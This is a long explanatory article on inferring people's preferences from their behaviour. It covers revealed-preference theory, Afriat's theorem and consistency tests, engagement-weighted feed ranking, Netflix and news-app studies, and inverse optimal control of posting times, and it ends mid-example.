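# Inferring what people want from what they do: revealed-preference models of user behaviour and their limits

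## What it means to infer wants from behaviour

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from a person's choice of one option when another was available. Economists developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s to study shoppers. Online services now rely on it at a far larger scale. They record what each person clicks on, how long they watch and when they leave, and treat this as evidence of what that person would like to see next.

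A viewer plans to watch a documentary after dinner but opens a video app and watches short clips for two hours. The next morning, they say they wish they had stopped earlier. Their plan, behaviour and later regret leave it unclear what they wanted.

### Four answers

According to revealed preference, the viewer wanted clips, because they chose the next clip perhaps two hundred times while the documentary was always one tap away.

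A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, such as in a survey, rating, setting or conversation. The viewer stated two preferences that don't quite match. Before dinner they said they wanted to watch the documentary, and the next morning they said they wished they had stopped earlier. Watching half an hour of clips and no documentary would have satisfied the second preference but not the first.

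A reflective preference is what a person would endorse with enough information and thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) cites the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, which is what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant facts, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The viewer's remark over breakfast is only weak evidence of such a preference, because they are short of sleep and may be repeating what people generally say about their phones. With more thought, they might decide that two hours of clips was a fair way to end a bad week. According to the entry, there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from their actual ones.

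Welfare is how well a person's life goes for them, and it may come apart from the satisfaction of any of their preferences. The same entry distinguishes three views of it. On one, welfare consists of material conditions such as food, shelter and health care. On another it consists of getting what one wishes for, and on the last it is a state of mind such as happiness. An evening of clips could cost the viewer sleep, frustrate their plan and still leave them more cheerful than the documentary would have. Only the wish-based view ties welfare to preferences in the everyday sense, and its defenders usually discount wishes that rest on misinformation or defeat themselves. (Philosophers also dispute what a preference is in the first place, a state of mind or merely a pattern in choices.)

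### Utility, cost and the option set

To calculate with preferences, researchers turn them into numbers. A utility function is a numerical ranking of options that a model says a person maximises. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, explains it with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes down her options, putting the ones she prefers on higher lines and the ones she likes equally on the same line. Any set of numbers that rises with the lines is then a utility function for Jill. If our viewer ranks the documentary above clips and clips above going to bed, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 300, 2 and 1. The numbers don't measure pleasure, and it makes no sense to read the second set as a passion for documentaries. (Economists can give the gaps between the numbers a meaning, but they need more than a ranking for that, typically choices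 among gambles.)

A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed. The documentary now has a cost of −3 and bed a cost of −1, and in the model, the person picks whichever option has the lowest cost.

Neither function can be used without an option set, meaning the alternatives a person could have chosen and was aware of when choosing. Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* illustrates the first condition with a story from the writer Tom Slee, in which a man falls down a well in remote country and his friend offers to throw him a rope for a million dollars. The man pays, which shows that he prefers paying to dying, but not whether he finds the price acceptable. The chapter on utility theory illustrates the second condition with Romeo, who takes poison in the tomb because he does not know that Juliet is alive. An observer who counted eloping with Juliet among his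 options would have to conclude that he preferred to die.

So the inference depends heavily on facts about the evening that a viewing log may not include. If the documentary had left the service that week, or the viewer had forgotten it was there, watching two hours of clips would be no evidence that they preferred clips to the documentary.

### Samuelson's proposal

Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization* that the theory of consumer choice that emerged in the 1870s started from utility, which then meant a quantity of felt pleasure or pain, rather than from choices. Critics objected that nobody could observe such a quantity. By the 1940s most theorists had reduced utility to a mere ranking of options, but that ranking was still in the consumer's head.

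In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson took the criticism further in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. He argued that explaining a purchase by the buyer's higher utility is circular when the purchase is the only evidence of that utility. He thought the newer theory of rankings was open to much the same charge, since many would deny that anyone can know by introspection the rate at which a shopper would trade one good for another. He proposed to start again from what shoppers buy, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis".

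Samuelson replaced utility with a requirement that choices be consistent. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they should not buy the second basket on a day when they can also afford the first. Prices and income determine which baskets the shopper can choose from. If the choices meet a strong enough consistency condition, an economist can construct a complete ranking from the purchases alone, and Afriat's theorem of 1967 extended the approach to a finite list of actual purchases. Our viewer would break Samuelson's rule by picking clips over the documentary on Monday and the documentary over clips on Tuesday, unless something relevant had changed, such as how tired they were.

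Inferring wants from behaviour is appealing because economists can check each other's evidence, such as receipts, which they cannot do with feelings. People also distrust what others say about their own tastes. Stafford imagines a man who talks about composers and concertos while his Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Most people will feel that the account is better evidence of what he likes.

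Samuelson's proposal mostly failed to get rid of the mind, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely declined to follow him that far. The economist Alan Isaac notes that Samuelson also softened his position, allowing by 1947 that the theory of choices and the theory of preferences could complement each other. The mind is hard to remove because, as the Romeo case shows, a choice points to a preference only together with some assumption about what the person believed. The more modest practice of inferring preferences from behaviour plus assumptions survived, and online platforms adopted it.

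### How a feed turns predictions into a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large stock and orders them for a particular person. Most social media feeds order items by predicted engagement. Engagement is recorded use of the service, such as clicks, likes, replies, viewing time and session length. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

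The successor to that system is unusually open to inspection. X, as Twitter has called itself since 2023, says its "For You" feed scores each post by a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), reported that the company added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of that code, describes the steps. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from elsewhere. For each post, the model makes about sixty predictions, including how likely the person is to like it, reply, copy the link, mute the author or report the post, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The system multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the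 results. It then makes some adjustments, such as multiplying the score of a post from an account the person doesn't follow by 0.75, before keeping the top 50 posts and showing about 35.

Here is a small version with five of the sixty predictions. The weights are from JOPR, and the predictions are invented for two posts that might reach our viewer.

| Prediction | Weight | Documentary trailer | Short clip |
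|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% → 0.020 | 10% → 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 3% → 0.150 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 1% → 0.200 | 0.5% → 0.100 |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 20 s → 0.080 | 45 s → 0.180 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% → −0.023 | 0.05% → −0.117 |
| **Score** | | **0.327** | **0.363** |

The clip goes first. If the engineers set the weight on viewing time to zero, the trailer goes first instead, with a score of 0.247 to the clip's 0.183.

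That flip shows that the revealed-preference assumption enters when someone decides that a second of viewing should count in a post's favour and a mute against it. The predictions involve no view about what anyone wants. A 10 per cent chance of a like is a forecast of a tap on a screen, which is right or wrong whatever the tap means. Milli and colleagues likewise write that engagement-based ranking can be seen as optimising for revealed preferences, because it treats engaging with a post as a sign of wanting to see it.

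X's engineers explain in the code that the weights also allow for how common each action is, so they are not a clean measure of how much an action reveals, either. Reports are so rare that the predicted chance of one would barely affect the score without a very large weight. This is why JOPR rejects a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The formula multiplies the weight by one person's predicted chance of reporting, and does not count reports that other people have made.

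The weights have also changed. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, discusses a file from the 2023 release in which a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes. In the 2026 code, a reply is worth 10 likes. Changes in the prediction model may explain some of that drop, but it is hard to believe that replying to a post became a fifth as good a sign of wanting it within three years. The Knight First Amendment Institute observes that companies tune their feeds to raise session length, engagement and return visits because those measures represent attention they can sell to advertisers. Such tuning tests the weights against more behaviour, so it doesn't establish what that behaviour reveals about what people want.

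### Prediction, recovery and benefit

When people say that an app knows what its users want, they may mean that a model predicts users' behaviour, that it recovers the goal behind the behaviour, or that serving that goal benefits the user. The evidence for each claim is different.

Prediction is the easiest to check, since a company only has to wait and see what the person does. Suppose the model gives a 95 per cent chance that our viewer will watch another clip at ten o'clock, and the viewer does so on 95 of a hundred such evenings. That is an excellent forecast, but it would be just as accurate if the viewer were delighted with the clips, too tired to make a decision, filling time before a phone call, or too slow to stop autoplay.

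These explanations predict different behaviour when conditions change. Without autoplay, a viewer who wants clips will keep watching them, while one who was drifting will probably stop sooner. To recover the viewer's goal, a model must predict such cases correctly and for the right reason, but a model trained only on evenings with autoplay may not have had a chance to learn the difference.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods that try to recover wants directly from behaviour. They estimate the reward or cost function that would make the observed behaviour optimal or nearly so, which engineers also call inverse optimal control. The researcher starts with a record of what someone did and a description of what they could have done at each point and what would have followed, then searches for a goal that makes the recorded actions good choices. For our viewer,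 the actions at each moment might be to take another clip, switch to the documentary or go to bed. The search might return a high value for clips, or a modest value for clips and a large penalty for switching. To choose between such answers, the researcher needs a planner, the part of the model that describes how a person turns goals into actions, including their mistakes and biases. If the planner doesn't allow for drifting, the method will explain the drifting as something the viewer wanted.

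Even if we infer a person's goal correctly, achieving it may not do them good. People act on concern for others, ideas of justice and commitments to tradition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, following the economist Amartya Sen. Preferences that explain their choices well may therefore be a poor guide to their welfare. Our viewer, for example, may have sat through the clips because a homesick friend kept sending them. In an earlier paper, from 1937, Samuelson disavowed "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept".

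A platform with good intentions can still misread what users want from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. A kind host might refill the bowl, even though the guest might be hoping the host will move it out of reach. A guest who empties a bowl of salad, however, may well want more. The paper also cites experiments in which people whom researchers induced to stay off social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. These findings are about groups, so the feed may still serve many people well. In the paper's account, longer sessions do mean happier users as long as impulse plays no part in the decision to continue, but a platform that measures only session length cannot tell whether that condition holds.

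## Testing choices against the options a person had

Samuelson's consistency rule compares purchases only two at a time, so it can miss inconsistencies across three or more. A shopper might buy basket A when B was affordable, B when C was affordable, and C when A was affordable. Any two of these purchases can be consistent with each other, but no ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The generalised axiom of revealed preference applies to chains of purchases of any length, so it rules out such cycles.

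### The generalised axiom

Suppose an economist knows what a shopper bought on each trip and the prices that day. Basket x is directly revealed preferred to basket y if the shopper bought x when y would have cost the same or less. Basket x is revealed preferred to y if a chain of direct comparisons leads from x to y. The generalized axiom of revealed preference requires that when x is revealed preferred to y, the shopper never buys y at prices where x would have cost strictly less. Buying y when the two cost the same is allowed, because the shopper may like them equally. Sydney Afriat introduced an equivalent condition, "cyclical consistency", in 1967, and Hal Varian gave the axiom its present name in 1982, according to Polisson and Quah (2024), *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*.

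In a simple example with two goods, coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2 on Monday, and a buyer takes one coffee and two teas. On Tuesday coffee costs 2 and tea costs 1, and the same buyer takes two coffees and one tea.

| | 1 coffee, 2 teas | 2 coffees, 1 tea |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 (bought) |

On Monday the buyer paid 5 for the tea-heavy basket when the coffee-heavy one would have cost 4. On Tuesday they did the reverse. Each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so the purchases violate the axiom. *Are consumers rational?*, a paper on such tests, points out that two observed baskets can be enough to show a violation.

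A utility function that values everything equally does fit these purchases, because a person who is indifferent between everything can buy anything on any day without contradiction. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, rules out this function by assuming that more of any good is always better. Economists generally make this assumption or a slightly weaker one.

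With the two purchases swapped, the buyer takes two coffees and one tea for 4 on Monday, when one coffee and two teas would have cost 5. On Tuesday they take one coffee and two teas for 4, when the other basket would have cost 5. The buyer never turned down a basket that cost the same or less, so the two choices don't contradict each other and the data pass the test.

### What Afriat proved

By Afriat's theorem, if a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom, some utility function fits it, meaning that the function assigns each purchased basket at least as high a value as anything else the shopper could have bought for the same money. If the list violates the axiom, no utility function fits unless it lets the shopper be indifferent to having more.

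The theorem also gives a way to find the function. For each purchase t, look for a utility level φ_t and a positive number λ_t, which is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper that day. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

φ_s ≤ φ_t + λ_t × (cost of basket s at day t's prices − cost of basket t at day t's prices).

In words, basket s can be better than basket t only to the extent that s would have cost more on the day the shopper chose t. In the failing example, each rejected basket would have cost 1 less than the one the shopper bought, so the two conditions are φ_Tue ≤ φ_Mon − λ_Mon and φ_Mon ≤ φ_Tue − λ_Tue. Adding them gives λ_Mon + λ_Tue ≤ 0, which is impossible because both λ values are positive.

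After the swap, each rejected basket would have cost 1 more than the chosen one, so the minus signs become plus signs. With both λs set to 1, any two utility levels no more than 1 apart fit both purchases perfectly. Levels of 0 and 0 make the baskets equally good, levels of 0 and 1 make the tea-heavy basket better, and levels of 1 and 0 make the coffee-heavy one better. The purchases therefore don't show which basket the buyer prefers.

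Therefore, if a person's choices pass the test, a set of utility functions fits them. Some differ only in their numbers, as in the documentary example, but others may rank the options differently. Krishnamurthy argues that the set can help predict what the person will do next, but that a single best estimate of the utility is not useful here. He presents the theorem as a form of inverse reinforcement learning with the extra step of checking whether any utility function fits before estimating one.

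The theorem also shows that if any utility function in which more is better fits a finite record of purchases, then so does one that is continuous and concave. Under a concave function, a mixture of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. So even if a shopper prefers extremes to mixtures, no finite record of purchases at ordinary prices can reveal it.

### Measuring how badly choices fail

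Long records of choices rarely pass the test exactly, and a single slip shouldn't count as much as constant contradiction. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index in the early 1970s. The economist multiplies each day's budget by the same factor e before working out what the shopper turned down, and looks for the largest e at which the contradictions vanish. In the coffee and tea example, a factor of 0.8 reduces each budget from 5 to 4. The rejected basket, which cost 4, is then no longer strictly cheaper than the budget, so the index is 0.8.

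Polisson and Quah interpret the index as a measure of wasted money. An index of 0.8 means that, under some utility function, the shopper could not have saved materially more than 20 per cent on any trip without being worse off. Under every sensible utility function, though, they could have saved about that much on at least one trip. This interpretation holds even when an economist sees only part of someone's spending, such as their groceries, because a shopper with other uses for money has reason not to waste it on any part.

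The largest consistency tests are experiments, because researchers can then control the budgets. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), 1,182 adults from a panel representing the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands each made 25 decisions online. In each round, a participant saw a line on a graph and chose a position on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The computer then picked one of the accounts at random, with equal chances, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one of the 25 rounds and paid the participant one euro for every four points. The slope of the line changed from round to round, which changed how many red points a participant had to give up for each extra blue point.

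The average efficiency index was 0.881. In their appendix, Choi and colleagues report that 269 people (22.8 per cent) had no violations and that 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian had suggested, though they add that no natural threshold exists. People aged 16 to 34 averaged 0.920, and those over 65 averaged 0.843.

The index depends on the worst contradiction, so one bad round can give a person a lower score than someone who makes many small errors. Still, it seems to measure something that matters outside the experiment. Households in which the person handling the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, after adjustment for income, education and other characteristics. This is a correlation, and the researchers' checks can't rule out every other explanation. One reason to expect a link is that others can exploit inconsistent buyers.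 A trader could buy each of the coffee and tea baskets for 4 on the day it was cheaper and sell it to our first buyer for 5 on the other day, making 2 from every 10 the buyer spent.

### Consistent is not the same as good

Twenty-nine of the Dutch participants put all or nearly all their points on the same colour almost every time. A person who always chooses blue passes the test with a perfect score, because the choices fit a utility function that counts only blue points. But both colours were equally likely to pay, so in the many rounds where blue points cost more, this person was turning down a better gamble.

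Choi and colleagues found a way to detect this. They added a mirror image of each person's data, with red and blue swapped, and recomputed the score for all 50 choices together. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. This method works only because the researchers knew from the experiment's design that the colours made no difference to the payoff. They could not have learned that from the choices alone.

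Compulsive use can pass the test in the same way. Someone who puts every spare euro into a slot machine, whatever the machine costs and whatever else is on offer, fits a utility function that depends only on the number of spins. They will still score 1 even if they hate the habit and have tried to quit. A viewer who chooses another clip two hundred times every night is similarly consistent. An economist needs other evidence to say that these people are acting against their own wishes.

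Rules of thumb cause a related problem. In the Dutch experiment, a cautious person would divide the points equally to guarantee the same payment whichever account the computer picked. A bored person might drag the pointer to the middle of the graph every time to finish sooner. Both would look infinitely averse to risk. Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may choose consistently because they have adopted a simple rule, in which case the ranking revealed by their choices may not be their true one.

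### When nobody can fail

A pass also means little if the budgets gave the person few chances to contradict themselves. Suppose a buyer facing the same coffee and tea prices has 5 to spend each day, has no preferences, and picks a random point on each day's budget line. They violate the axiom only if they could also have afforded Monday's pick on Tuesday, with money to spare, and could have afforded Tuesday's pick on Monday. The picks that meet each condition cover a third of that day's line, so the chance of a violation is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine, and the other eight in nine random buyers pass.

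If Tuesday's income is raised to 12, the buyer can afford everything they could have bought on Monday, and nothing on Tuesday's budget line was affordable on Monday. Every buyer then passes the test, whatever they choose. The same happens whenever only income changes, not relative prices, because the budget lines are then parallel and never cross.

Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a consumer who passes a revealed-preference test over ten grocery trips to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They prove that if budgets are sampled at random and demand changes smoothly with prices, enough observations will expose any consumer who departs from the model by more than a given amount. The number of observations their result guarantees is enough rises steeply with the number of goods.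 Ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the departure to be detected multiplies that number by about 32 with two goods and about 8,000 with ten. The number is an upper bound on how many observations are needed, and they stress that applying it requires knowing how smooth demand is, which an analyst often doesn't.

The Dutch participants' average score of 0.881 is hard to interpret without knowing how people choosing at random would score. The usual check is to simulate such people, an idea that goes back to the economist Gary Becker in 1962. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 of them with the same kind of budgets. All of them violated the axiom, and their average score was 0.659. About 5 per cent scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. The Dutch result is informative because the 25 budget lines crossed often enough for random choices to violate the axiom.

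### Choices without prices

A streaming subscriber pays nothing extra to watch another video, so an economist studying a viewing log has no price or ordinary budget to work with.

Replacing prices with minutes would give the test no power, because an hour-long documentary uses up an hour of the evening on Tuesday just as it does on Monday. If the viewer has three free hours one night and one the next, the budget lines shift without crossing, and every way of filling the time passes the test.

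Afriat's theorem relates two lists of numbers, one describing the conditions a person or system faces and the other describing the response. The conditions don't have to be actual prices. Krishnamurthy applies the theorem to radar, treating a drone's manoeuvres as prices and the radar's reactions as purchases. An analyst can therefore use any positive numbers as prices, and the hard part is justifying that choice.

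Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, tried this with two sets of online data. The first came from a fantasy market that Yahoo ran in 2005, where players traded imaginary shares in technologies. Aprem and Krishnamurthy used a technology's "buzz", the number of people searching for it on Yahoo, as its "price", and the average trading price of its shares that day as the quantity chosen. They looked at Wi-Fi and WiMAX, two rival wireless standards, from 1 to 29 April. The data for the whole period failed the test, but the data up to 17 April passed, and a model in which the traders' utility changed on 18 April fitted the rest. Intel announced a WiMAX chip at about that time, which is encouraging for the method, though it is only one event.

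Aprem and Krishnamurthy's YouTube data covered 7,605 popular videos over 15 periods of about a month, from July 2012 to September 2013. They set the price of a video at 1 divided by its number of subscribers, and the quantity at its number of views. A video with 100,000 subscribers therefore had one hundredth the price of one with 1,000. They chose these measures because views tend to rise with subscribers, and because the sum of views divided by subscribers stays fairly constant for popular videos and can stand in for a budget. After compressing the data to about half as many dimensions to save computing time, they found that it satisfied the axiom with a probability of 0.9.

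It is hard to know what passing the test means for viewers. Nobody gives up more to watch a video because few people subscribe to it. Subscribers may also watch a video mainly because the service shows it to them, in which case a low "price" measures visibility. Fifteen observations on thousands of goods are also few by Gauthier and colleagues' standards. The views are totals for everyone on the site, so the utility function that fits them needn't describe any one person. One viewer could make contradictory choices every evening without affecting the result.

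### Items nobody saw

A shopper can usually look along the whole shelf, while a feed shows a few items at a time, in an order the platform chose. People click more on items near the top partly because they are more likely to see them, an effect called position bias. A click therefore depends on both whether the person saw the item and whether they wanted it, and a click log doesn't separate the two.

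Suppose a clip sits at the top of the page, where 90 per cent of users notice it, and a documentary sits twenty places down, where 10 per cent do. If 9 per cent of all users click the clip and 2 per cent click the documentary, the clip gets more than four times as many clicks. But 10 per cent of the users who notice the clip click it, compared with 20 per cent of those who notice the documentary, so the documentary is twice as appealing to users who notice it.

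The missing click on the documentary could therefore come from someone who considered it and passed, or from someone who never scrolled that far. For the second person the documentary was never in the option set, so only the first revealed a preference. (Some economists treat not looking as a choice too, since attention takes effort.)

If an analyst gets the option set wrong, even the consistency test can give the wrong result. Say our viewer prefers documentaries. On Monday the app puts one at the top and they watch it. On Tuesday it puts clips at the top, and they watch those because they don't notice the documentary further down. These choices look contradictory if the analyst assumes both options were available on both nights, but not if the analyst counts only what the viewer noticed. The opposite error can occur when a platform shows someone the same kind of thing every night and their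 lack of alternatives looks like a stable taste.

An analyst can separate the effect of an item's visibility from that of its appeal if the platform varies the order of items for reasons unrelated to what the user likes. For example, if a documentary sometimes appears at the top by chance, the analyst can compare its clicks there with its clicks lower down.

### Taste and recommendation at Netflix

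Netflix has both the data and the random variation to try this at scale. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the viewing of about 2 million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025, with roughly 7,000 titles to choose from. (All but one of the authors worked for Netflix, and the other was a paid contractor.)

In their model, a subscriber each day chooses one title or none. The utility of a title is the sum of three terms:

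utility = match with the subscriber's taste + bonus for being recommended + chance.

The model learns a list of numbers for each title, and titles that appeal to the same people get similar lists. It summarises the subscriber's viewing history as another list of the same length, and multiplies the two to get the taste term. The recommendation bonus depends on the title and on where it appears: in the large banner at the top of the page, among the 25 titles in the top-left block, or in the wider block of 100. Subscribers are more likely to choose titles with higher totals, and the option of watching nothing on Netflix starts from zero.

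Netflix recommends thrillers to people who like thrillers, so a simple comparison between people who did and didn't see a recommendation would credit the recommendation with viewing that would have happened anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues instead compare cases where the recommender had the same information but happened to show different titles, partly because it randomizes some of its choices to learn from them. To check their model's results, they ran a separate five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, they showed one category of title more often and others less often, and measured how viewing shifted. The model's predicted shifts had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured shifts.

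People to whom Netflix recommends a title are more likely to watch it than an average subscriber who gets no recommendation. The study's main result divides this gap into three parts. Selection, the greater interest these people already had in the title, accounts for 51.3 per cent. Exposure, the boost a recommendation would give to an average subscriber's chance of watching, accounts for 6.8 per cent. Targeting, the extra boost for the people Netflix actually picks, accounts for the remaining 41.9 per cent.

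The share for exposure is small, but a recommendation still roughly triples an average subscriber's chance of watching. If 1 in 1,000 average subscribers would watch a title on a given day without a recommendation, the study's averages imply that recommending it would raise that to about 3 in 1,000. Among the people Netflix picks to receive the recommendation, about 16 in 1,000 would have watched anyway, and about 30 in 1,000 watch once it is recommended. On these figures, nearly half of the viewing in this group would not have happened without the recommendation, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to taste or all of it to the algorithm.

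Some of the split depends on the model. It applies the same bonus to a title in a given place for every subscriber, so it can't represent someone who follows suggestions more than others do. In the model, targeted users respond more only because of their tastes and the other titles available to them. The taste term also comes from past viewing, which recommendations partly shaped. If Netflix spent last year steering a subscriber towards crime series, this year's model may count the resulting habit as taste.

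Zielnicki and colleagues also estimate that replacing the current system with random recommendations would cut engagement by 16 per cent, and recommending the most popular titles to everyone would cut it by 12 per cent. They make no precise claims about how much subscribers benefit. Their bonus combines several ways a recommendation might work, such as making someone aware of a film or telling them they would probably enjoy it, and these have different implications for welfare. Subscribers also pay a flat fee, so prices can't be used to work out what an extra evening of viewing was worth to them.

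### Interests, exposure and clicks in a news app

The Netflix study has no record of what subscribers said they liked. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) uses such a record from a mobile news app, along with the app's recommendation lists and clicks from January to June 2026. Comparing these records shows how different the same user can look depending on which one an analyst uses.

Park could compare the news categories in 698 users' profiles with the articles they opened. For 77 per cent of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. Some of these matches occur by chance, because people tend both to list popular categories and to click on them. When Park shuffled the profiles among users, the figure was still 62 per cent. It was 55 per cent with random lists of the same length, drawn according to how common each category was. Stated interests did help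 predict what a person would read, but less than one would think from the 77 per cent figure alone.

A stricter measure is the overlap between a user's full list of stated interests and their three most-clicked categories. It is the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The average score was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled profiles and 0.14 for random lists.

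That low score somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. A user who lists ten interests and reads about only three of them scores 0.3, even if they never open anything outside the list. Many users also clicked very little, and among those with at least ten clicks the average rose to 0.31. However, the app stores only the current version of each profile, and some users may have edited their interests after noticing what they read. Such edits would make the stated preferences look like better predictors than they were.

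The recommendation lists were a poor guide to what users had to choose from, because they left out most of the articles users opened. For about 11,400 clicks, the app had a recommendation list for the same user on the same day. Only 11.3 per cent of the clicked articles were on that list, compared with 9.1 per cent expected if the app had drawn its lists at random from all the articles it recommended that day. Most clicks came from elsewhere in the app, including 65 per cent from headline sections.

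The lists also contained a wider mix of news than people read. The largest category made up 37 per cent of recommended items but 69 per cent of clicks. This gap doesn't by itself show that users turned down variety, because they had far more recommendations than clicks, and a handful of clicks can't cover many categories. When Park randomly cut each user's recommendations to match their number of clicks, much of the difference disappeared, though clicks remained somewhat more concentrated.

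An analyst also cannot tell from the logs whether users turned anything down. The logs record that an article was on a list, but not whether it appeared on the user's screen or whether the app produced the list before the click. Park recommends that apps log what they display in every section and date each change to a profile. With those records, an analyst could discard the articles that never reached the screen, but would still have to guess which of the rest the user had noticed.

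## Inferring a cost function from viewing and posting times

A log that leaves out what a person saw usually still records when they acted. Someone who posts at nine in the evening could have posted at another hour, so researchers can compare the times the person chose with the times they passed over. In *Learning to Optimize via Wasserstein Deep Inverse Optimal Control*, Wang, Song and Zha (2018) tried to learn a user's "true cost function" from such records. Most earlier models of online activity described statistical patterns, such as one post making another more likely soon afterwards. Wang and colleagues wanted to find the goal that produces the patterns, which they expected would help platforms understand what causes users' behaviour.

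### Costs and the effort of changing

In their model, each user starts from a baseline, written P, which is how they would behave if they weren't optimising anything. The user can depart from the baseline to reduce their costs, but changing takes effort, such as time or money. They settle on the behaviour Q that minimises

expected cost under Q + γ × divergence of Q from P.

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The number γ sets how much effort a given change takes.

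The best Q has a simple form:

dQ/dP ∝ exp(−c/γ).

The probability of a course of action is proportional to its baseline probability times exp(−c/γ), a factor that shrinks as its cost c rises, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose our viewer's baseline at nine o'clock is an even chance of clips or the documentary, and the documentary's cost is 1 higher because it takes concentration. With γ = 1, the documentary's factor is 0.37 times that of the clips, so the viewer picks the documentary 27 per cent of the time. With γ = 4, moving away from the baseline takes more effort, so the viewer stays closer to it and picks the documentary 44 per cent of the time.

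The researcher supplies a baseline and searches for the costs that make the recorded sequences of events most probable. Wang and colleagues represent the cost function with a neural network, so it can take many shapes.

### Moving events in time

The divergence does not depend on how similar two sequences are. If the baseline has a post at 8:00 and the user posts at 8:05, the two sequences count as different, just as they would if the user had posted at midnight. If the baseline gives a sequence zero probability, the user in the model never adopts it, however low its cost. The estimation also becomes unreliable when the predicted and observed sequences barely overlap, which Wang and colleagues think is likely with real users.

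They therefore replace the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The analyst takes a sample of baseline sequences and moves each one to the sequence that minimises cost plus γ times the distance moved. If the baseline is a post at 8 p.m. and distance is in hours, the user will post at 9 p.m. only if the cost is at least γ lower then, and at midnight only if it is at least 4γ lower.

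To estimate the costs, Wang and colleagues train two neural networks against each other. One represents the cost function, which determines where the baseline sequences move. The other learns to distinguish the moved sequences from the real ones, while training adjusts the costs to make the two harder to tell apart.

The new distance takes into account how close two times are, but the analyst still needs a baseline. If someone posts at nine and their baseline is eight, then nine must have a lower cost than eight. If their baseline is ten, nine must have a lower cost than ten, and if it is nine, the costs need not differ. Wang and colleagues note that their method needs only samples of baseline behaviour, not a formula for it, and they leave to future work the case where nothing is known about the baseline. In describing their experiments, they don't say where the baseline samples came from.

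### What the predictions tested

They tried the method on four sets of records.

| Records | Users | Events | Events per user | What the method had to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet television | 7,100 | 2,392,010 | 337 | Which of 436 programmes |
| Yelp reviews | 100 | 35,093 | 351 | Which of 17,213 businesses |
| Reddit discussions | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Which of 1,403 groups |
| Twitter posts | 280,000 | 550,000 | 2 | Which user posts at a given time |

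In each case, they fitted the method to between 50 and 80 per cent of the events and predicted the rest. For the first three datasets, they ranked every item for a user and counted how often the right one came first or in the top five. For each Twitter post, they ranked all 280,000 users by how likely each was to be the one who posted at that moment.

The Wasserstein method did best on all four. On television, Yelp and Reddit, its success rate was on average 10 to 20 per cent higher than those of the simpler divergence version and a method that imitates behaviour without estimating costs. The divergence version also estimates a cost function, so the improvement over it is evidence for the new distance, not for the idea that users minimise costs. The Wasserstein method also beat two statistical models of event times, which Wang and colleagues take as support for viewing users as optimisers.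 But those models assumed fixed patterns of behaviour, so the Wasserstein method's greater flexibility could also explain the result.

The Twitter records average just under two posts per user, some of which went into the test. That is very little data for learning one person's costs, so much of what the method learned must have come from patterns that users share. Wang and colleagues report that friends' behaviour influences when 90 per cent of the Twitter users post, while the rest are more "self-centric". They don't explain how they sorted the users.

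The only test was how well the model predicted held-out events. Nobody asked the users what they found costly, or checked the inferred costs against anything else about them.

### One posting record, three cost functions

A small example shows why good predictions can't establish that the costs are right. Someone posts in the evening 80 per cent of the time and in the morning 20 per cent, and γ is 1. With a 50/50 baseline, dividing each time's share of posts by its baseline share gives 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for evenings and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for mornings. Mornings cost more than evenings by the natural logarithm of the ratio of these two numbers, which is ln(1.6/0.4) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

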